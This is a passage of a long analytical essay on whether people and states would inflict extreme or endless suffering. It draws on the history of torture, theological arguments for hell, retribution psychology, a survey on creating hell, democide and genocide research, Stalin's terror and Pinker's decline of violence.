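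Langbein (1977), in *Torture and the Law of Proof*, calls the traditional explanation a "fairy tale". He argues that torture had been declining since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, as courts began to use forced labour, transportation and imprisonment. These punishments were milder than death, so judges could impose them without full proof if the evidence convinced them. Courts therefore needed torture less, though it was still legal. They could now send the weaver to the galleys on the evidence of the knife and the cups, without a confession.

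The timing supports Langbein. Critics had been making Beccaria's main points for centuries without much effect, and Prussia abolished torture for most crimes in 1740, 24 years before his book. Courts in eighteenth-century Auvergne and Brittany rarely used it. English juries could convict on circumstantial evidence, and England never made torture a regular part of criminal trials. Greater sympathy for criminals can hardly explain that difference, since England hanged people in public for theft.

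Langbein's theory explains the decline of torture better than it explains the formal bans, because a law that courts rarely use can stay in force for a long time. Austria's criminal code of 1769 let judges impose lesser punishments without full proof, but it kept torture, which Austria abolished only in 1776. Humanitarian writers may well have influenced the abolition.

If Langbein is right, pressure to confess should return wherever the rules make ordinary convictions too difficult. He thinks this has already happened in the United States, in a milder form. London's main criminal court heard 12 to 20 jury trials a day in the 1730s, whereas the average felony jury trial in Los Angeles took 7.2 days in 1968. American prosecutors came to rely on plea bargaining, in which defendants confess in return for a lighter sentence than they would get if convicted at trial. By the 1970s, this produced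 as many as 99% of felony convictions in some places. Like torture, the threat of a longer sentence can make an innocent person confess.

If torture ended because people came to sympathise with suspects, it should return when they stop, for example because they see suspects as terrorists or class enemies. The Great Terror and S-21 fit this prediction better than Langbein's, because neither the troikas nor Duch's interrogators had to satisfy a strict law of proof, yet they extracted confessions anyway. The American debate after 2001 was about preventing attacks, so making convictions easier would not have settled it either.

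European courts had other ways of convicting people that could replace torture. Those methods would not have helped Duch's interrogators, who had to document conspiracies that mostly did not exist.

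## Would people who believe in endless punishment carry it out?

In the traditional Christian and Muslim view of hell, nothing the damned do will ever end their punishment, whereas an interrogator can stop after getting a full confession. Theologians have developed detailed arguments that this endless punishment is just. If believers were willing to inflict it themselves, that would be strong evidence for agential s-risks, because they would want the suffering for its own sake and want it to last forever.

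### Why might someone deserve it?

By the early fifth century, critics were objecting that nobody could deserve eternal punishment for sins that took only a short time. Augustine replied in *City of God* that no law limits a punishment to the length of the crime. He noted that a slave who struck his master once might spend years in confinement, that exile ends only because the exiled person dies, and that execution removes a criminal from society for good. These examples show that a punishment can outlast the crime, but they don't show that it can justly last forever.

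Augustine argues that Adam deserved eternal punishment because he threw away a good that might have been eternal, and that all of Adam's descendants inherit his guilt. He says God mercifully saves some of them but leaves many more under punishment, to show what everyone deserved.

Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, argued from the greatness of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* describes his example. Suppose that God forbids you to look in a certain direction, and you believe that looking would save the whole of creation. If you looked, Anselm thought, you would commit a sin that you could never adequately pay for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* sets out this kind of argument in steps, which shorten to:

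1. Other things being equal, a crime is more serious if its victim has a higher status.
2. God's status is infinitely high.
3. Every sin is a crime against God.
4. Every sin is therefore infinitely serious and deserves an infinitely serious punishment.

Thomas Aquinas, the most influential medieval theologian, gave several arguments for endless punishment. In one, he reasons that someone who offends an infinite God deserves an infinite punishment, and since no creature could experience infinitely intense pain, the punishment has to be infinite in length. This argument appears in New Advent's *Question 99. God's mercy and justice towards the damned*, which is part of a supplement to his main work that his followers compiled from an earlier commentary.

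In *The Summa Theologica*, Aquinas bases endless punishment more on the damage that sin does. He argues that a serious ("mortal") sin destroys a person's love of God, much as an injury can destroy the power of sight. Only God can repair this damage, and the punishment lasts as long as the damage does. Lesser sins leave the love of God intact and deserve only temporary punishment. Aquinas also limits the severity of hell. The damned suffer an infinite loss because they have lost God, but their other pain, though endless, is finite in intensity.

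### Does the punishment fit the crime?

Many philosophers reply that no human being could do enough harm to deserve infinite punishment. Effingham (2024) remarks that after 26 million years, even Vlad the Impaler, a fifteenth-century ruler notorious for his cruelty, must have served his time.

Defenders of hell can answer that sin deserves endless punishment because its victim is God. But most people who believe in retribution think guilt also depends on what the offender knew and intended, and nobody on Earth sees God clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the smallest offence costs a person all happiness forever, there is little room to punish worse offences more. A king who executed both jaywalkers and murderers would still be unjust if he gave the jaywalkers a gentler death. Aquinas partly avoids this problem by exempting lesser sins from endless punishment, though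 all mortal sins still bring punishment of the same length.

Some defenders concede that a lifetime of sin deserves only finite punishment, but argue that the damned never stop sinning. The philosopher Leibniz wrote in 1708, in a passage that Strickland quotes, that the damned therefore commit infinitely many sins. Reasonable Faith's *Do the damned in hell accrue further punishment* defends a modern version, in which the damned hate God more and more implacably.

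But continued sin does not guarantee endless punishment. Suppose a man arrives in hell deserving 1,000 years. If each year's new sins deserve at least another year, he will never get out, but if they deserve only six months, he will finish his sentence after 2,000 years. Anyone making this argument also has to explain why the man never repents. If he can't repent, it is hard to see why his later sins should count against him. If he can, his punishment might end, though Aquinas rules this out by holding that nobody can receive grace after death.

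A human jailer who tried to imitate hell, and who accepted only Leibniz's argument, would have to release a prisoner who sincerely repented. The jailer would not have to do so if they thought that a past offence already deserved infinite punishment.

### Hells that end

Origen, a third-century theologian, thought that God would eventually save even the demons. A church council condemned the doctrine of universal salvation in 553, but universalists have continued to defend it. The Victorian writer George MacDonald argued that suffering "weighs nothing at all against sin", because it does not repair the harm. He thought justice requires sinners to repent and God to forgive them and undo the damage they caused.

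Annihilationists believe that the damned eventually cease to exist, perhaps after a period of suffering. One argument is that everything depends on God for its existence, so complete separation from God would mean ceasing to exist. Aquinas thought annihilation could not be the penalty for sin, because a person must exist to deserve anything and sin does not destroy existence.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that both alternatives are popular among lay Christians and supported by scholars of many denominations, and that Sufism, an old tradition within Islam, emphasises mercy over retribution. So not all of the world's 4.4 billion Christians and Muslims believe in endless torment, let alone want to inflict it.

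### Do the saints enjoy watching?

Critics of hell often cite Aquinas's view that people in heaven see the sufferings of the damned perfectly, so that they enjoy their own happiness more and thank God for it. In New Advent's *Question 94. The relations of the saints towards the damned*, he adds that the saints feel no pity for the damned, because pity would mean wanting the suffering to end, which would go against God's justice.

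Aquinas also says that the saints rejoice in the punishment only indirectly. They are pleased by God's justice and their own escape, and enjoying the pain as such would be hatred, which has no place in heaven. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes Aquinas on the saints' joy but leaves this distinction out of its main text. The distinction shows that Aquinas was not describing sadists, but it would not help the victims much. Aquinas thought that justice for the damned consisted partly in their pain, so nobody could provide that justice without the pain, whereas a torturer who wants information may accept it without inflicting pain.

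Aquinas did not want the living to behave like the saints in heaven. He thought it right to pity sinners in this world because God can still save them. He also reports Augustine's view that Christians pray for their enemies because they may yet convert, and that Christians would no more pray for people they knew would end up in hell than for demons. The eighteenth-century American preacher Jonathan Edwards similarly told Christians to love even the wicked, since God might love them.

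This restraint depends on not knowing who will be damned. Ideological fanatics are certain that their enemies are irredeemably evil, so they could believe in hell without feeling this restraint.

### Do people punish for desert or for deterrence?

The psychologist Kevin Carlsmith and his colleagues studied retribution in ordinary people. They usually described a crime, varied its details, and asked participants to choose a sentence. Some details should matter more to people who want to deter crime than to people who want to give criminals what they deserve. For example, if a thief expects to gain $100, a fine has to exceed $200 to make the theft unprofitable on average when the police catch half of all thieves, and $1,000 when they catch one in ten. Someone who wanted to deter theft would therefore punish it more harshly when thieves were harder to catch.

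In the first study in *Why Do We Punish* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002), the sentences that 336 participants gave depended heavily on how serious and how morally wrong the offence was, but not on how likely the police were to detect it or how common it was. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), by the same researchers, tested whether people punish to keep dangerous offenders off the streets. In its two experiments, participants gave longer sentences for more serious crimes, but the offender's likelihood of committing another crime made no difference.

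In *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment* (Carlsmith, 2006), participants knew only that a crime had taken place and could look for more information before choosing a sentence. They mainly wanted information relevant to retribution. In a further experiment, students received a random selection of information, and those who got retributive information tended to be more confident in their sentences, according to The Psychologist.

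People don't always describe their motives this way. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two studies with nationally representative samples, in which people supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected the consequences of those laws. A desire for retribution may also influence support for torture. Researchers reported in a Nieman Watchdog article that support for torturing a suspect depended on what he had done in the past, not on how likely he was to know anything useful.

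Many of the earlier experiments asked participants for a "fair" sentence, which may have prompted them to think about what offenders deserved. *Is It All About Retribution* (Twardawski, 2020) questions the consensus that people punish mainly for retribution. Even if the consensus is right, these experiments don't suggest that most people want endless punishment. Participants wanted longer sentences for worse crimes, and someone who cares about proportion has a reason to object to hell.

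### A survey on creating hell

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* asked about endless punishment directly in an online survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It kept 1,084 respondents after excluding those whose answers seemed careless or dishonest.

Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, "we should create it" in order "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The other two were that the respondent would, if they could, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and that the world should have such a system.

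In another question, respondents chose how long "the most evil or extremely immoral people" should experience "extreme, unbearable pain", with 11 options from "Not at all" through "Millions of years" to "Forever". The last question was "Of all the people in the world, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever?" Respondents answered on a slider from 0% to 100%.

A person met the researchers' combined criterion for a statement if they agreed with it (at least 5 out of 7), chose "Forever", and said that at least 1% of people deserve this punishment. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people.

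| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there is none | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of participants thought at least 1% of people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher.

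People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a sadism questionnaire (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match) and on several questions about ideological fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest and may partly reflect some respondents' habit of agreeing with survey statements regardless of content.

### How far can we trust the answers?

The researchers excluded 65% of the people they surveyed, for reasons that included failing attention checks, admitting to dishonest answers and contradicting themselves. Before these exclusions, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Among the Chinese respondents who remained, a quarter said at least 10%. Many of the original answers were evidently careless, and some of the remaining ones may be too.

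Random clicking can't easily explain the main results. People who answered at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in 11, and nearly always pick at least 1%, so only about 4% of them would meet the combined criterion. But anyone who always chose the highest answer would meet it.

The researchers also found that the share of people who met the criterion hardly changed when they put the excluded respondents back in, so their choice of exclusions did not produce the result. But if most of the excluded people had clicked at random, adding them should have pulled the share down towards 4%. Either many of them meant what they said, or careless people give this pattern of answers about as often as careful ones.

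The comparison between countries is less certain than the overall finding. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, with a margin of error of around 5 or 6 percentage points. Online samples also don't represent whole populations, and words such as "evil" and "deserving" may change meaning in translation. Many people answered inconsistently, and in the non-Western samples, agreement on single questions was much higher than the combined figures.

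Even sincere respondents may not have imagined what they were endorsing. It is easy to say in a survey that evil people should suffer forever, and respondents didn't have to choose the victims or hear them scream. Carlsmith found that people reject the consequences of laws they support in principle, which is a good reason to expect that many respondents would refuse to inflict such punishment. The survey is better evidence that a substantial minority find endless punishment acceptable in principle than that they would carry it out.

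### Would believers leave it to God?

Christianity and Islam both teach that God created hell and that judgement belongs to God alone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges that most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous, and that no serious theologian is known to have proposed one. Its concern is people who misread the doctrine or use it to excuse their own cruelty.

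Some might also want to make scripture come true. The essay's precedent is the jihadist group ISIS, which attached importance to the Syrian town of Dabiq because a saying attributed to Muhammad names it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. But that prophecy describes a battle for humans to fight, whereas a believer who built a hell would be taking over a task that scripture gives to God.

The burning of heretics shows that people can inflict terrible punishments for religious reasons other than imitating hell. Aquinas argued that heretics deserved death even more than forgers did, because they corrupted the faith that gives life to the soul. He said the Church should warn them first and then hand the stubborn ones over to the secular authorities. To people who believed that a preacher's errors could send thousands to endless suffering, burning the preacher might look like a way of protecting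 everyone else. An English law of 1401 ordered that heretics be burned in public to frighten others away from heresy.

The authorities often spared heretics who recanted, at least the first time, which suggests that they wanted submission more than suffering. But Queen Mary's government burned Thomas Cranmer in 1556 even though he had recanted several times. As archbishop of Canterbury, he had annulled the marriage of Mary's parents and helped make England Protestant. Retribution was probably a large part of the motive, although the government may also have wanted to make an example of him.

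Some people who thought that heretics would burn forever did not want to prolong their pain on Earth. When Geneva condemned the theologian Michael Servetus in 1553, the reformer John Calvin wanted him dead but asked for a beheading instead of a burning, which the city council refused. At some English burnings, the authorities allowed the victims bags of gunpowder to speed their deaths. But these cases are weak evidence about whether people would carry out endless punishment, because the executioners expected God to continue the punishment after death. They also had no way to keep anyone alive and in pain indefinitely, which future technology might change.

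Someone who thinks that evil people deserve endless pain but doesn't believe in hell can't leave the punishment to God. The survey suggests that such people exist. China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was in the group of countries with the highest support for creating hell, while mostly Muslim Pakistan was in the lower group. But the respondents who supported creating hell may not share the majority's beliefs, and Buddhist and folk traditions in China have their own hells, usually temporary ones. Comparing believers and non-believers within the same country would be more informative.

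## Does state cruelty grow when power is unchecked?

Most people who say in a survey that they would create a hell have no way to do it. A ruler who wants enemies to suffer has police, prisons and an army, so it seems natural to expect more powerful rulers to be crueler. A state can be powerful in two senses. It has high capacity if it can find, arrest and move large numbers of people. Its power is unchecked if courts, elections, rivals, a free press or disobedient subordinates can't effectively restrain it. Sweden has high capacity and many checks, while a warlord may have little capacity and few checks.

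How threatened the rulers feel also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that Iranian security forces killed thousands of people during a few days of protests in January 2026. The government faced a new danger that month, but it had not become more capable or less restrained.

### Rummel's "Power Principle"

The political scientist R. J. Rummel claimed that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." He used the word "democide" for governments' murder of unarmed people. It covers genocide and massacres, but also deliberate famines and deaths from reckless treatment in labour camps.

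Rummel estimates in *20th Century Democide* that governments murdered almost 170 million people from 1900 to 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. Fifteen regimes that each murdered at least a million people account for 151 million of these deaths. Murders by democracies make up about 1% of all the deaths he counts, including those in battle. He thinks that churches, unions, parties and newspapers in a free society pull leaders in different directions, which makes it hard for leaders to agree on murdering their own citizens or to keep such a plan secret.

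Rummel's totals are probably much too high. In a 2017 assessment of his work, the political scientist Barbara Harff says that he nearly always favoured the highest guesses and used an extremely broad definition. For example, he thought the Soviet camps had killed almost 40 million people in about 70 years. Even Alexopoulos's high estimate for 1930–55, when the camps were largest, is 6 million or more. Replacing his figure with 6 million would reduce his world total by a fifth.

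Rummel's ranking of regimes would still hold after this correction. *Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) attributes 61.9 million deaths to the Soviet Union, and even 28 million would be many times its figure for all democracies together. Rummel later raised his world total to 262 million, partly because he decided that colonial rule had killed more people than he had thought. That revision is harder to reconcile with his theory, since some of the colonial powers were democracies.

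Death tolls by regime type cannot show that a lack of checks caused the killing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* ranks regime types in the same order, but people call a regime totalitarian partly because of how it treats its subjects. The totals also leave out unchecked rulers who killed hardly anyone. Harff therefore calls power a permissive condition, not a root cause. Rummel himself found in a 1995 article that, after regime type, involvement in war or rebellion best explained democide, which suggests that threat also matters.

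### Which upheavals lead to genocide?

A better test compares governments that committed genocide with governments that faced similar crises and did not. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, examined 126 civil wars, violent changes of regime and similar upheavals that began between 1955 and 1997. Of these, 35 led to genocide or to "politicide", her term for an attempt to destroy a political group. Her model used six risk factors:

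- a long record of upheaval
- an earlier genocide
- an elite with an "exclusionary" ideology, which justifies persecuting or eliminating some category of people
- autocracy
- an elite from an ethnic minority
- little foreign trade

The model correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and 66 of the 91 other upheavals. It raised 25 false alarms, almost as many as its correct warnings. A country in upheaval with none of the six risk factors had an estimated 2.8% chance of genocide. Autocracy alone roughly tripled that to about 9%, so more than nine in ten autocracies with no other risk factor would still get through their crisis without genocide.

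Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, found a problem with the dates. For upheavals that led to genocide, Harff had used information from the year before the killing began. For the others, she had mostly used information from around the start of the upheaval. Someone making a forecast at the start of a civil war wouldn't know whether or when a genocide was coming, so Hazlett took the information for every case from the year before the upheaval. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of genocide, with Hazlett's coefficients converted into the same form as Harff's:

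| Risk factor | Harff | After Hazlett's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Earlier genocide | 3.4 | 1.8 (not statistically significant) |
| Elite from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 1.6 (not statistically significant) |

The correction strengthened the link with autocracy. But Hazlett also built a model based on the strategic motives of regimes that feel threatened, and it predicted genocide better than Harff's, including in cases he had not used to build it. A lack of checks is therefore a risk factor, but mostly for governments already in trouble.

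### How much democracy does it take?

Genocide is rare, so researchers also study more common abuses such as torture, political imprisonment and killings by police. Davenport and Armstrong (2004) examined the years 1976 to 1996 with methods that did not assume each step towards democracy would have the same effect. They found that democracy made no difference to human rights violations until it reached a certain level, after which more democracy went with fewer violations. If this is right, a dictator who allows a weak parliament and an election he can't lose has probably not made people safer from these abuses.

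Hill and Jones (2014), in *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice*, tested which facts about a country help to predict how abusive its government is. They started with a model that used only a country's wealth and population, and checked whether adding other facts made it more accurate. They also used machine learning, shuffling one fact at a time among the cases and measuring how much worse the predictions became.

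Democracy and civil war predicted abuse very well, but Hill and Jones consider these results nearly circular. A government that jails and kills many opponents would soon stop counting as a democracy, and researchers identify civil wars partly by counting the dead, many of whom are civilians. Judicial independence and a constitutional right to a fair trial also predicted less abuse. These findings are more useful because they concern a particular check on power, and a country can have elections without independent courts. But governments that respect rights may simply be more willing to tolerate independent judges.

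Checks also seem to weaken when people are frightened. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights*, democratic institutions do not limit torture when a government faces violent dissent, perhaps because citizens who feel threatened stop holding leaders to account. In 1989, an elected government in Sri Lanka that was close to defeat by Marxist rebels let its death squads act without restraint. The squads killed 13,000 to 30,000 people in about six months, in one of the genocides and politicides that Harff's model missed.

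### Why most autocracies don't commit mass killing

About half of the world's countries are autocracies, according to a count by the research institute V-Dem, cited by 80,000 Hours. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Early Warning Project says that on average one or two countries a year begin a new mass killing, which it defines as the killing of at least 1,000 non-combatants within a year because of their group identity. Its latest assessment covers 168 countries, so even if every new mass killing happened in an autocracy, only about 1 to 2.5% of autocracies would begin one in a typical year.

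India, which holds competitive elections, had the highest risk among countries without a mass killing already under way. The Wire reports that the project's December 2025 assessment gave it a 7.5% chance of a mass killing by the end of 2026.

Most autocrats have no reason to kill on that scale. Harff's example is Saudi Arabia, an autocracy with what she codes as an exclusionary ideology. But it has had no civil war or regime collapse in recent decades, and nearly all the genocides and politicides on her list happened during or soon after one. Her other example, Uzbekistan, shows how quickly this can change. In May 2005, after an armed uprising in the city of Andijan, Uzbek troops fired on a crowd there and killed hundreds of people.

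An autocrat can usually deal with smaller threats by jailing a few leaders and buying off others, which takes fewer resources than mass killing. Mass killing ties up soldiers and police, destroys the tax base and can make foreign governments cut off trade. It can also create new enemies, as the massacres of Maya villagers did in Guatemala.

But a low number of killings doesn't mean a government is mild. If people expect the police to torture protesters, they may never protest, so no protesters are tortured. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) points out that counts of abuses miss this kind of fear.

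### Violence against people without a vote

Colonial rule is a difficult case for Rummel because the same government could answer to voters at home and kill people abroad. He replies that democracies carried out such killings in secret, behind censorship and lies, so their power was in fact unchecked. This explanation fits some cases less well, including the American occupation of the Philippines. In 1902 American soldiers told a Senate committee about torturing Filipinos with water, and newspapers covered the hearings. Voters had the information, but the United States kept the Philippines for another four decades.

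A simpler explanation is that Filipinos had no vote in American elections. Elections mainly protect the people who take part in them, so a state can have strong checks on how it treats citizens and almost none on how it treats everyone else. Britain's elected government ruled Kenya through colonial officials, who detained tens of thousands of people without trial during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s and hanged more than 1,000.

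We can't tell from Harff's data how common this was, because she counted only independent states. Algeria enters her list in July 1962, the month it became independent, so the list includes the killings that followed but nothing France did in the preceding eight years of war. The comparison between autocracies and democracies after 1955 therefore leaves out much of the violence democracies were responsible for.

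More democracy among settlers could make cruelty worse. In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argues that settlers who governed themselves were often more murderous towards indigenous people than distant imperial governments were, because the settlers wanted the land. California became a state in 1850, and its elected legislature paid for militia campaigns against Native Americans. Many voters knew about the violence and wanted it. The historian Benjamin Madley estimates that settlers, militias and soldiers killed at least 9,500 to 16,000 Native Americans there between 1846 and 1873.

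Mann's main argument is that murderous ethnic cleansing is a danger in states that are becoming democratic. Once a government claims to rule for "the people", someone has to decide who the people are. If two ethnic groups claim the same territory, each may fear living as a permanent minority in the other's state. He thinks the danger is greatest when both have a realistic chance of setting up their own state and when the existing state is divided and radicalising. In Burundi, for example, voters chose the country's first Hutu president in 1993. Officers from the mainly Tutsi army murdered him a few months later, and about 50,000 people died in the killings that followed. Mann accepts that a government carrying out murderous ethnic cleansing is no longer democratic.

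This may be compatible with Harff's finding that autocracies are more dangerous than partial democracies, because her figures apply only to countries already in upheaval. She notes that partial democracies, especially poor ones, are substantially more likely to have an upheaval in the first place. Suppose that over ten years 30% of partial democracies and 10% of autocracies suffer an upheaval, and that genocide follows in 5% of the upheavals in partial democracies and 15% of those in autocracies. The overall risk would then be 1.5% for both. Mann and Harff could both be right, because partial checks on power may help a government behave better in a crisis while also making a crisis more likely.

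### Torture that leaves no marks

Checks on power can change how a government hurts people without stopping the cruelty. In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali studies "clean" torture, which causes severe pain but leaves few lasting marks. Examples include electric shocks, forced standing and near-drowning. He finds that police and soldiers from democracies, especially Britain, France and the United States, were early users of many of these methods. They had more reason than a dictator's police to fear that a prisoner would show scars to a judge or a reporter. The methods spread to many authoritarian states later in the twentieth century, as human rights organisations began to monitor those states too.

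Clean torture is not necessarily milder, and its victims have more trouble getting help because they have no wounds to prove what happened. Rejali's history is good evidence that monitoring influenced torturers' choice of methods, but weaker evidence about the total amount of torture, since nobody can count cases that left no trace.

Titova and colleagues show how visible cases of repression can mislead. In their model, a government that faces organised activists can give in to them or repress them, openly or in secret. When secrecy becomes easier, the government represses more people but fewer of them openly. For example, it might go from 100 open beatings and 50 secret ones to 40 open and 130 secret. An observer who saw only the open beatings would report a 60% drop, although the total had risen from 150 to 170.

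There is some evidence that concealed repression can take the place of open repression. Brazil's military regime told its torturers to "press hard without leaving marks", and records from the country's truth commission show that concealed repression tended to be higher when open repression was lower. Titova and colleagues estimated total repression in Russia for each month from 2020 to 2025. Open repression rose, in line with well-known indexes, but their estimate of the total was close to its maximum throughout, which suggests that the earlier years were less free than they looked. The estimate is indirect, though, because it depends on the model and on what Russians tell pollsters about opposition groups.

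The model also suggests that monitoring should reduce total abuse if it makes abuse harder to hide, even if more cases come to light. Surprise prison visits by doctors who know the signs of clean torture are one example. If inspectors look only for scars, police may just switch to methods that don't leave them.

### Does complete control make terror unnecessary?

Two well-known theories make opposite predictions about what a regime does once it has crushed its opponents. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains that armed groups use violence to stop civilians from helping the enemy, and that they need informers to punish only those who do. Where a group fully controls an area, people are willing to inform and hardly anyone dares to help the other side, so it needs little violence. Where it is dominant but not secure, it does more selective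 killing. Where it has almost no control, nobody informs, and it is more likely to kill indiscriminately. Kalyvas found broadly this pattern in villages in the Argolid region of Greece during the German occupation and civil war of 1943–44.

Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that this logic applies to ordinary tyrants but not to Hitler or Stalin. A tyrant uses terror to frighten opponents and can ease it when none are left. Totalitarian terror, in her view, reaches its full extent only after the real opposition is gone. The regime then turns on "objective enemies", whose race, class or background makes them guilty whatever they have done, and it can always use its ideology to define more of them.

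Stalin's Soviet Union is a good test because his control grew while he remained in power. In 1993 the historians J. Arch Getty, Gábor Rittersporn and Viktor Zemskov published the secret police's own figures for death sentences:

| Year | Death sentences in secret police cases |
|---|---|
| 1930 | 20,201 |
| 1932 | 2,728 |
| 1934 | 2,056 |
| 1936 | 1,118 |
| 1937 | 353,074 |
| 1938 | 328,618 |
| 1939 | 2,552 |
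| 1940 | 1,649 |

The figures up to 1936 fit Kalyvas's argument. In 1930 peasants were rioting in large numbers against collective farming, and by 1936 their resistance had collapsed and death sentences had fallen by 94%. But these figures leave out the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions of people while the state was still taking their grain, so they greatly understate how many people died as the state gained control.

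In 1937 Stalin's rivals had been out of power for years and nobody was fighting the government, yet death sentences rose more than 300-fold. Arendt's theory can explain this rise, unlike Kalyvas's. The order that set the quotas targeted groups such as former kulaks (peasants the state considered rich), clergy and former members of other parties. A former kulak who had obeyed every rule since 1930 was still a target, so the terror gave such people little reason to obey. Kalyvas might reply that his theory is about violence meant to control people, not violence meant to get rid of them.

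Killing on the scale of 1937 did not last even though Stalin's power remained unchecked, which is hard to reconcile with Arendt's theory. In November 1938 the leadership abolished the troikas, the panels that had sentenced most of the victims, and death sentences fell by more than 99% the following year. Stalin was at least as secure as before, and many former kulaks remained. The regime was still deadly. The secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in the spring of 1940, who are not included in that year's figure, and the camps kept filling.

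Fear explains the timing better than either theory does. Khlevnyuk has argued that Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy a "fifth column" of people who might side with an invader. Almost all of the supposed conspirators were harmless, but Stalin was badly placed to find this out because his interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to plots, and any official who doubted the confessions risked arrest. An unchecked ruler can therefore feel less safe as his real control increases, because people are afraid to tell him he is safe. This partly reconciles the theories. Kalyvas is right that a secure regime needs little violence, but such a regime may still use it because its ruler doesn't know he is secure.

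### When subordinates and the public object

Even a dictator needs other people to drive the buses, sign the forms and fight the wars, and he may have to change his plans if enough of them object. The best-known example from Nazi Germany concerns the killing of disabled people, which the regime called "euthanasia". From January 1940, doctors and other staff murdered patients from hospitals and care homes in gas chambers at six sites. They sent families false death certificates but made mistakes, telling some that a relative had died of appendicitis when surgeons had removed the appendix years earlier.

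Several judges and church leaders complained privately. On 3 August 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the murders from the pulpit. He warned that if the state could kill "unproductive" people, no one would be safe, including soldiers who came home disabled. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang him, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would lose the region's support during the war if they did. On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of patients.

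The protest probably influenced the decision, though it may not have been the only reason. By then the programme had killed just over 70,000 people, roughly its planners' original target, as the historian Henry Friedlander points out in *The Origins of Nazi Genocide* (1995). Still, the regime had reason to avoid a public quarrel two months after invading the Soviet Union, when it badly needed soldiers whose relatives could have been among the victims.

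The murders continued after the halt. Staff had never stopped killing disabled children, and in many hospitals they kept killing adults by starvation and drug overdose, which attracted less attention than buses and smoking chimneys. Estimates of the programme's total victims reach 250,000, so most may have died in ways that the order of August 1941 did not stop. As with clean torture, the perpetrators responded to public attention by turning to methods that were easier to hide.

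About 100 of the men who had run the gas chambers went to occupied Poland, where they helped set up and run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. About 1.5 million people, nearly all of them Jews, died there. No German bishop preached a sermon like Galen's against those camps. The regime had isolated the Jews from their neighbours years earlier and killed them far from German towns, and few of the people whose help Hitler needed had Jewish relatives.

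## Have slavery, torture and mass killing declined for good?

No war since 1945 has come close to killing as many people as the Second World War, and nearly every country has outlawed slavery. If these changes are permanent, past atrocities may be a poor guide to the future. The psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) makes the best-known case for a long decline in violence.

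### Pinker's six declines

Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to the statistician Nassim Taleb, explains that the book describes six separate declines:

- raids and feuds between tribes
- violent crime
- slavery, execution by torture and similar practices
- wars between great powers and between developed countries since 1945, which historians call the Long Peace
- civil war and terrorism since the end of the Cold War
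- smaller-scale violence such as lynching, rape, spanking and cruelty to animals

The explanations differ too. As the Long Now Foundation (2012) summarises them, states grew strong enough to stop their subjects killing one another, and trade became more profitable than plunder. Later, Enlightenment ideas, literacy and a more cosmopolitan outlook turned people against slavery and witch-hunts.

Pinker (2011) said that we may be living in the most peaceful time our species has known. He doesn't claim that the peace will last, and repeatedly says that major violent shocks could still happen. His dispute with the statisticians is mostly about whether the danger of a great war has fallen at all since 1945 or we have just been lucky.

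### How one war can dominate a century

The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, according to figures cited in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). War sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, and the tail exponent describes how quickly larger wars become rarer. If the exponent is *a*, the chance that a war is at least *k* times some minimum size is 1/*k*^*a*, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

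Take an exponent of 0.5, so that the chance is 1 divided by the square root of *k*. Suppose that 25 wars in a century each kill at least 10,000 people. On average, one of the 25 will be at least 625 times the minimum size, because the square root of 625 is 25. That war kills at least 6.25 million people. Two of the 25 will kill at least 1.56 million, three at least 690,000, and so on. The table uses these numbers as the sizes of the wars in a typical century, and compares them with a century in which the exponent is 2:

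| | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest war | 6,250,000 | 50,000 |
| Second largest | 1,560,000 | 35,000 |
| Third largest | 690,000 | 29,000 |
| Smallest 20 wars together | 890,000 | 270,000 |
| All 25 wars | 10,000,000 | 430,000 |
| Largest war's share of deaths | 62% | 12% |

With the heavier tail, one war kills more people than the other 24 combined. Someone who lived only through the years without that war would greatly underestimate how dangerous the century was.

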